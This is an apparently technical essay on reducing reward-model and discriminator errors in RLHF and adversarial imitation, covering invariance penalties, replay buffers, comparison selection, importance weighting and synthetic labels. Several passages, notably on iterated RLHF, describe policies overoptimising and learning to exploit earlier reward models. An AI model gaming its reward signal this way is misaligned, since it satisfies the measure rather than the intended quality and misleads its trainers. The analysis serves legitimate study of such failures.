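The second term penalizes the scorer if multiplying every score by a slightly different number would reduce the loss in that setting. If length is a strong clue in one setting and useless in another, a scorer based on length would need a large multiplier in the first and zero in the second, so it can avoid the penalty in both only by ignoring length.

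The settings can be different human experts or, as Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest, successive versions of the policy whose samples remain in a replay buffer. They tested the penalty on simulated robots with ten expert demonstrations. With a replay buffer, adding the penalty raised the average true reward of Ho and Ermon's method from 2,163 to 4,291 for a four-legged robot and from 942 to 2,353 for HalfCheetah. The gains were smaller when training used only the latest policy's samples, from 18 to 26 for the four-legged robot and from 2,577 to 2,788 for HalfCheetah. Ovinnikov and Buhmann take this as support for using past policies as settings.

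The benefit of consistency regularization is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, and an ordinary gradient penalty also raised the first two scores, to 3,292 and 1,983. In a simple navigation task, the regularized discriminator usually did better than the unregularized one when $\lambda$ was well chosen. But when the discriminator took two steps per round, the unregularized version did better than the regularized one at all four penalty strengths.

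The penalty as they use it also doesn't require sorting samples by policy version. If all the data are treated as a single setting, a discriminator that has minimized its loss cannot lower that loss further by rescaling its scores, so its penalty is zero whatever features it relies on. Some of the gain may therefore come from limiting the discriminator's confidence during training rather than from discarding unreliable features.

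Separating the versions would make the test more meaningful, but with source labels the penalty could also remove signals of quality. Suppose that three successive versions of a policy write long answers 30, 60 and 75 percent of the time, while humans do so 60 percent of the time. The ideal score advantage of a long answer falls from 1.25 to 0 to −0.69, so the penalty discourages the reward model from relying on length. Suppose also that 10 percent of human answers contain a factual error, compared with 40, 25 and 15 percent for the three versions. The ideal deduction for an error shrinks from 1.79 to 1.10 to 0.46, so the penalty also discourages the model from relying on errors as a signal. The penalty doesn't remove a difference that the policy can't change, such as the gripper's colour in Żołna and colleagues' experiments, because it stays equally predictive across versions. TRAIL's constraining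 sets would remove that kind of clue.

Policy versions are better suited to preference labels, because labelers can apply the same standards to each version. Suppose the longer answer wins 70 percent of the time in an early pool, because longer answers happen to be more accurate, but only 50 percent in a later one. A reward model that could not detect accuracy would still learn a bonus for longer answers of about $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ if it were trained on both pools together. An invariance penalty would discourage this bonus. But with only 50 pairs in each pool, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so chance could produce much of the apparent change.

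The penalties remove different distinctions and put different aspects of quality at risk:

| Penalty | Sample coincidences | Systematic surface features | Quality at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency under $T$ | Those that $T$ changes | Those that $T$ changes | Anything good or bad that $T$ changes |
| Penalty on one named feature | Only those involving that feature | The named feature | Quality that usually accompanies it |
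| Invariance across policy versions, source labels | Those that differ between pools | Those the policy has learned to change | Improvements the policy has made |
| Invariance across policy versions, preference labels | Those that differ between pools | Those whose link to the labels changes | Little, if labelers' standards stay the same |

For a small recent pool, consistency regularization is safest with alterations that would be harmless in the policy's answers, such as replacing a word with an equally suitable synonym. Altering length is riskier, and a developer who makes the reward model insensitive to length should track the length of the policy's answers and be ready to limit it separately.

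## Does keeping older samples solve the problem?

A developer can enlarge a small pool by keeping samples from earlier versions of the policy in a store called a replay buffer. Each training batch then mixes samples from the buffer with the latest ones. This gives the reward model more examples to learn from, but some of them come from a policy that has since changed.

Old labels usually remain correct after the policy changes. A source label stays true, and so does a preference label as long as labelers keep the same standards. But older samples may not represent the responses the reward model has to score next.

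Older samples help most against sample coincidences. In the earlier example, enlarging a pool from 20 policy outputs to 200 left almost no features missing by chance. Adding 180 outputs from earlier versions of the policy would work as well as adding 180 new ones if the earlier versions used the features equally often. Keeping older samples does not remove systematic surface features, such as a difference in length that every version of the policy shares.

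When samples are labeled by source, replay adds examples only to the policy's class. Żołna and colleagues' discriminators memorized the block arrangements in 100 human demonstrations, and keeping more policy frames would not have added demonstrations.

### Recent and long-term buffers

Researchers used replay before applying it to language models. Ma and colleagues trace it to adversarial image generation, where Shrivastava and colleagues used a history buffer in 2017, and to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* in imitation learning. Both methods used it to stabilize training.

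VARL, the method from *Right in the Right Way*, uses two buffers. One holds the policy's most recent answers that passed the automatic check. The other, called a reservoir, holds a roughly uniform random sample of all passing answers so far. Each buffer supplies half of the policy answers in a discriminator batch. At the end of training, answers from the first tenth of the run still make up about a tenth of the reservoir.

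The researchers cite mode cycling and forgetting, not overfitting, as their reasons for using the buffers. In mode cycling, the policy switches from one kind of output to another and later returns to the first because the discriminator no longer penalizes it.

The earlier length example shows how a buffer can reduce such swings. In it, 60 percent of human answers are long. The ideal score gives long answers an advantage of 1.25 points when the policy writes them 30 percent of the time and a disadvantage of 1.79 points when it writes them 90 percent of the time. If half of the policy answers come from a buffer in which 60 percent are long, the advantage shrinks to 0.61 and the disadvantage to 0.69. The reward still pushes the policy in the right direction, but less strongly, so the policy is less likely to overshoot.

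Keeping old samples can also make the policy overshoot. Suppose humans write long answers 60 percent of the time, and the buffer contains only answers from a time when the policy did so 30 percent of the time. An equal mix of buffered and current answers then matches the human share only when the current policy writes long answers 90 percent of the time, and the discriminator keeps rewarding length until then. A reservoir gradually takes in newer answers, so this error should fade, but slowly late in training, when each new answer has only a small chance of entering.

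The researchers did not compare runs with and without the buffers, so it is unknown how much the buffers contribute to VARL's results. The buffers probably did not prevent the swings in story length when the discriminator read full stories, since that experiment changed only what the discriminator read.

Results from robotics are mixed. In Ovinnikov and Buhmann's experiments, Ho and Ermon's method without the invariance penalty did far better with a replay buffer than without one on the four-legged robot, but much worse on HalfCheetah. The runs with and without a buffer also differed in other ways, which may explain part of these gaps.

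### Older comparisons in a language model discriminator

Ma and colleagues tested replay by adding it to GAD, which trains a policy to imitate GPT-5 Chat. Their pool holds 4,096 comparisons and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. Each comparison contains a prompt, GPT-5 Chat's response and one response from the policy.

At each step, the discriminator trains on 256 comparisons, half of them new and half drawn at random from the pool. Ordinary GAD uses 256 new ones, so both versions train on the same number of examples. The policy always learns from its own new responses, so the older ones affect it only through the discriminator's scores.

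This pool covers only the most recent 16 steps of a 748-step run, or about 2 percent. If 256 comparisons enter at every step, each one is reused only about 0.5 times on average before it leaves, so the discriminator has little opportunity to memorize it.

The researchers trained policies based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three pairs of runs for each. Both runs in a pair started from the same warmed-up checkpoint and used the prompts in the same order. Three judge models then scored the policy's answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the policy's percentage of the combined score, averaged over four sets of prompts, so 50 means the answers scored equally well.

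| Policy | Judge | Before distillation | GAD | GAD with older comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Replay improved the averages by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. If the reference answer scores 8, a rise from 48.7 to 49.9 percent means the policy's answer goes from about 7.6 to about 8.0. Replay did better in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and prompt set, but Ma and colleagues point out that these are not independent tests because they share prompts and reference answers.

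In one run of each version, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses, measured just before each update, averaged only slightly higher with replay (90.3 percent) than without it (89.4 percent). But accuracy varied less with replay. The lowest value rose from 41.4 to 46.1 percent, and accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

These figures cannot distinguish overfitting from forgetting. Overfitting would lower accuracy on unseen responses from the policy version that generated the latest batch, while forgetting would lower it on responses from older versions. Each run's policy also generated its own test responses, so a steadier policy could have produced the smoother curve. The discriminator in ordinary GAD has little chance to memorize its examples, so memorization was probably not the main problem that replay solved.

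### How older samples change the score

With a replay buffer, the discriminator's ideal score is still a log density ratio, but the denominator becomes a mixture of the current policy $\pi$ and the older policies $h$. If a share $\rho$ of the policy's responses comes from the buffer,

$$f^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{(1-\rho)\,\pi(y \mid x) + \rho\,h(y \mid x)},$$

plus a constant for each prompt.

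Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher writes A 80 percent of the time and the current policy 20 percent. With only new responses, A's ideal score exceeds B's by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77.$$

If the older policies wrote A half the time and $\rho = 0.5$, the mixture contains 35 percent A and 65 percent B. The gap falls to $\log(0.8/0.35) - \log(0.2/0.65) \approx 2.01$. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on the latest version of the policy.

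In this example, the smaller gap would not change the policy's training, because GRPO's rescaling removes the effect of the gap's size when there are only two different scores. Replay affects training when it changes the order of the responses or, if there are at least three different scores, their relative spacing.

The researchers describe such a case with correct answers, hallucinations and unhelpful refusals. The table adds illustrative numbers.

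| Response | Teacher | Latest policy | Older policies | Score with new responses only | Score with half older responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hallucination | 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.69 | −1.01 |
| Refusal | 10% | 55% | 10% | −1.70 | −1.18 |

The latest policy hallucinates less often than the teacher, so a discriminator trained only on new responses scores a hallucination as highly as a correct answer. The policy could then start hallucinating again. Including older responses keeps the score for hallucinations low, but it would also lower the score for a good habit if the policy had once overused it.

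Ma and colleagues also prove that the discriminator's total loss is at least $\rho$ times its loss on the older comparisons. With $\rho = 0.5$, for example, a total loss of 0.1 means that the loss on older comparisons is at most 0.2, far below the 0.69 from guessing. A low total loss therefore rules out forgetting the stored comparisons, but the discriminator could still have memorized them, because memorizing the whole pool would also produce a low loss.

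### When older samples make the score more accurate

Older samples make the estimated score less noisy, but they also bias it towards the past. Let $V_{\text{fresh}}$ and $V_{\text{pool}}$ be the variances of the scores learned without and with the pool, and let $B^2$ be the squared bias that the pool introduces. If training only on new responses is unbiased, replay lowers the average squared error when

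$$V_{\text{pool}} + B^2 < V_{\text{fresh}}.$$

Ma and colleagues assume this holds but do not measure the three quantities. The assumption that training on new responses is unbiased may also fail if the discriminator overfits them.

In the two-response example, the condition depends on the size of the recent pool. Suppose the discriminator estimates the score gap by counting A and B among $n$ new policy responses, and uses the exact frequencies for the teacher and the older policies. By a standard approximation, the squared error is about $6.25/n$ with new responses alone and $0.77/n + 0.59$ with the mixture, where 0.59 is the squared bias. The mixture is more accurate only if there are fewer than about nine new responses.

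Older samples help much more if the policy has moved less. If the older policies produced A 25 percent of the time instead of 50, the squared bias falls to about 0.02, and the mixture is more accurate for up to roughly 220 new responses. Replay therefore suits a small recent pool if the older samples come from a similar policy. A real discriminator estimates many features at once, so its scores are noisier and older samples could help in larger pools too.

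### Keeping old preference labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares ways of combining preference labels from several rounds. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model for five passes over the data and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy, which restarted from the same supervised model every round.

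They compared three datasets for the reward model:

- the 1,000 comparisons from the latest round;
- a fixed-size mixture with equal shares from every round so far;
- all the comparisons so far, which came to 4,000 by the last round.

Using all the data led to the highest gold reward, especially when the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was between 50 and 200. The mixture was only slightly better than the latest data alone. Training on the latest data was still much better than keeping the reward model from the first round, with which gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Gold reward stayed positive with all three retrained versions. The ranking was already visible in the second round.

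The first reward model and the one trained only on the latest round each had 1,000 comparisons, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between them. Responses from a trained policy seem to make better training data, presumably because they include the behavior that an earlier reward model wrongly rewarded.

Once a dataset includes some recent comparisons, its size seems to matter more than the exact share that is recent. By the fourth round, the mixture held about 250 new comparisons and 750 older ones, but it did at least as well as 1,000 new ones. The full dataset covered the same rounds as the mixture and had four times as many comparisons, so its advantage came from quantity. Developers should therefore add new labels to the old ones instead of replacing them.

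The experiment does not show that the older labels reduced memorization, because five passes over 4,000 comparisons also give a reward model four times as many training steps as five passes over 1,000. The reward models trained on the smaller datasets may have learned too little, as happened with fewer than 2,000 comparisons in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. The usual test for overfitting would help determine whether they learned too little or memorized their training data.

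Restarting the policy probably helped keep the old comparisons relevant. Each new policy began by writing responses like those in the first dataset, so the reward model still needed to score them accurately. If a policy trains continuously instead, its early responses may become less useful.

In another experiment, each round continued training the previous round's policy while using the mixed dataset. These policies overoptimized in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Better labels may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier reward model.

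Old reward models can preserve information too. The researchers tried combining all the reward models so far by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights gave little improvement over using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score came close to the results of training on all the data. But every stored reward model then has to score the policy's responses, so each round takes more computation than the last.

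### Selecting the most relevant comparisons

A developer with a large dataset of old comparisons can also train only on those that resemble the current policy's writing. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried this with GPT-2 medium and about 75,000 human comparisons. The policy answered each prompt in the dataset, and an embedding model measured how similar the answer's style was to the preferred and rejected responses. They then selected 2,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. After one round of reinforcement learning, they repeated the selection with the new policy.

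They tried four selection rules and compared the resulting policies with ordinarily trained ones, whose reward model was fitted to either 2,000 random comparisons or 75,000. The table shows win rates in the first and second rounds, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge.

| Responses that had to resemble the policy's | Against 2,000 random comparisons | Against 75,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 54% → 55% | 38% → 41% |
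| Preferred in half the cases, rejected in the other half | 50% → 53% | 36% → 55% |
| Rejected | 53% → 57% | 37% → 55% |
| Preferred | 56% → 59% | 40% → 41% |

Selected comparisons were generally somewhat better than the same number of random ones. In the first round, however, all four policies clearly lost to the policy that used the larger dataset. The better match did not make up for discarding 97 percent of the labels.

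The second-round results are hard to interpret. The rule that did best against 2,000 random comparisons won only 41 percent of judgements against 75,000 comparisons, while the rule that did worst against the 2,000 won 55 percent. Sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 judgements per figure, so variation between training runs may explain much of this pattern.

Selection can also recreate the problem of a small pool. The reward model trains on 2,000 comparisons with a similar style, and chance patterns in them can influence its scores. The filter does adapt to the policy, since only 51 to 71 percent of the selected prompts were the same in both rounds, but it matches the policy's style rather than its mistakes.

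### How weighting can recreate a small pool

Importance weighting keeps every old comparison but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* multiplies each comparison's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\pi$ is the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write the preferred response and five times as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 10. With unlimited data, this produces the reward model that best predicts preferences between the current policy's responses, without any new labels.

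With limited data, a few comparisons can dominate. The effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

gives the approximate number of equally weighted comparisons that would produce the same amount of noise. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. Then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(10 \times 50 + 990 \times 0.5)^2}{10 \times 50^2 + 990 \times 0.5^2} = \frac{995^2}{25{,}247.5} \approx 39.$$

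The dataset still contains 1,000 comparisons, but it is about as noisy as one with 39. Ten comparisons account for half of the total weight, and a wrong label on one of them counts as much as wrong labels on 100 of the others.

The researchers' error bound grows for the same reason. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward model's excess loss on the current policy's responses is at most

$$4W\mathfrak{R}_N + WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

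Here $W$ is the largest possible weight, $N$ the number of comparisons, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ a measure of how easily the reward model could fit random labels. Raising $W$ from 1 to 50 makes the bound 50 times as large. Returning the second term to its original size would take 2,500 times as many comparisons.

Weights can be much larger than 50 for language models, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If two responses have 106 tokens in total and the new policy makes each token 10 percent more likely, the weight is $1.1^{106}$, or about 24,000.

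For this reason, the researchers drastically weakened the weights in their language model experiments. They replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90 percent old policy and 10 percent new policy, which limits the ratio to 10, and then raised the ratio to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002, and a pair of responses that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.95. This avoids a small effective sample size but removes most of the correction.

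The full method still outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on a summarization task with Pythia 1B. Averaged over three runs, ordinary reinforcement learning beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time, while the full method beat them 73.6 percent of the time after two rounds of retraining the reward model. A gold reward model provided the labels and also judged the results.

Most of the gain may come from another part of the method. After each round, the researchers also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a test with one run per setting, ordinary training won 59.6 percent of comparisons, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5 percent. Adding one reweighted reward model gave 68.6 percent, and adding two gave 71.7 percent.

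Changing the strength of the weighting had no consistent effect either. With exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, the win rates were 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent. The tests did not include a comparison with a reward model retrained with all weights equal to one. Retraining alone might help, because a new reward model could make different errors from the ones the policy had learned to exploit.

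The method kept its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning when the researchers reduced the number of comparisons. But the full dataset had 278,496 comparisons and the weights were nearly equal, so this result is only weak evidence of how strong weighting would perform on a small dataset.

### Learning from new responses without new labels

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) introduced reward learning on policy, which combines old human labels with the policy's unlabelled responses. They first ran ordinary RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They then retrained the reward model using responses from the trained policy, and trained a new policy starting from the supervised model.

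In the better of the two versions, the policy writes ten responses to each prompt, and another model groups them by meaning. If one group contains at least half of the responses, its highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the prompt is discarded. These synthetic comparisons are added to the human ones.

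On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8 to 50.2 percent with simulated judges and from 55.1 to 57.4 percent with human judges. It rose even though the synthetic labels agreed with simulated annotators only 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when the policy was asked to choose between two responses and 56 percent when the old reward model was used.

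Such labels contain little information about quality. In the linear scorer used earlier, 10,000 labels that are right 59 percent of the time are about as useful as 324 perfect ones if the mistakes are random. Systematic mistakes are worse because adding more labels does not average them out. Lang and colleagues found that the preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the synthetic labels could teach the reward model to favor longer responses.

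The other version creates no preference labels. To remove superficial information, it trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what two responses to the same prompt have in common and discard what differs. The win rate with simulated judges rose to 49.1 percent. But two responses to the same prompt can also differ in quality, so the method relies on the human comparisons to keep it from discarding differences that the reward model could need.

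*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports weaker results for synthetic comparisons, using its own implementation. On summarization, the method's win rate with Pythia 1B was 57.1 percent, compared with 62.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning, though results varied widely between runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 72.8 percent, compared with 80.5. On a chat task, the method raised Pythia's win rate slightly, from 21.3 to 23.6 percent, but lowered Qwen's from 66.1 to 60.8.

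The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Lang and colleagues' filter accepted prompts whose responses tend to share a meaning, such as a request for synonyms of a word, and rejected prompts whose responses tend to differ, such as a request for a short biography of any famous scientist. Two good summaries of a post can emphasize different parts of it, so the most common meaning among ten summaries may not belong to the best one.
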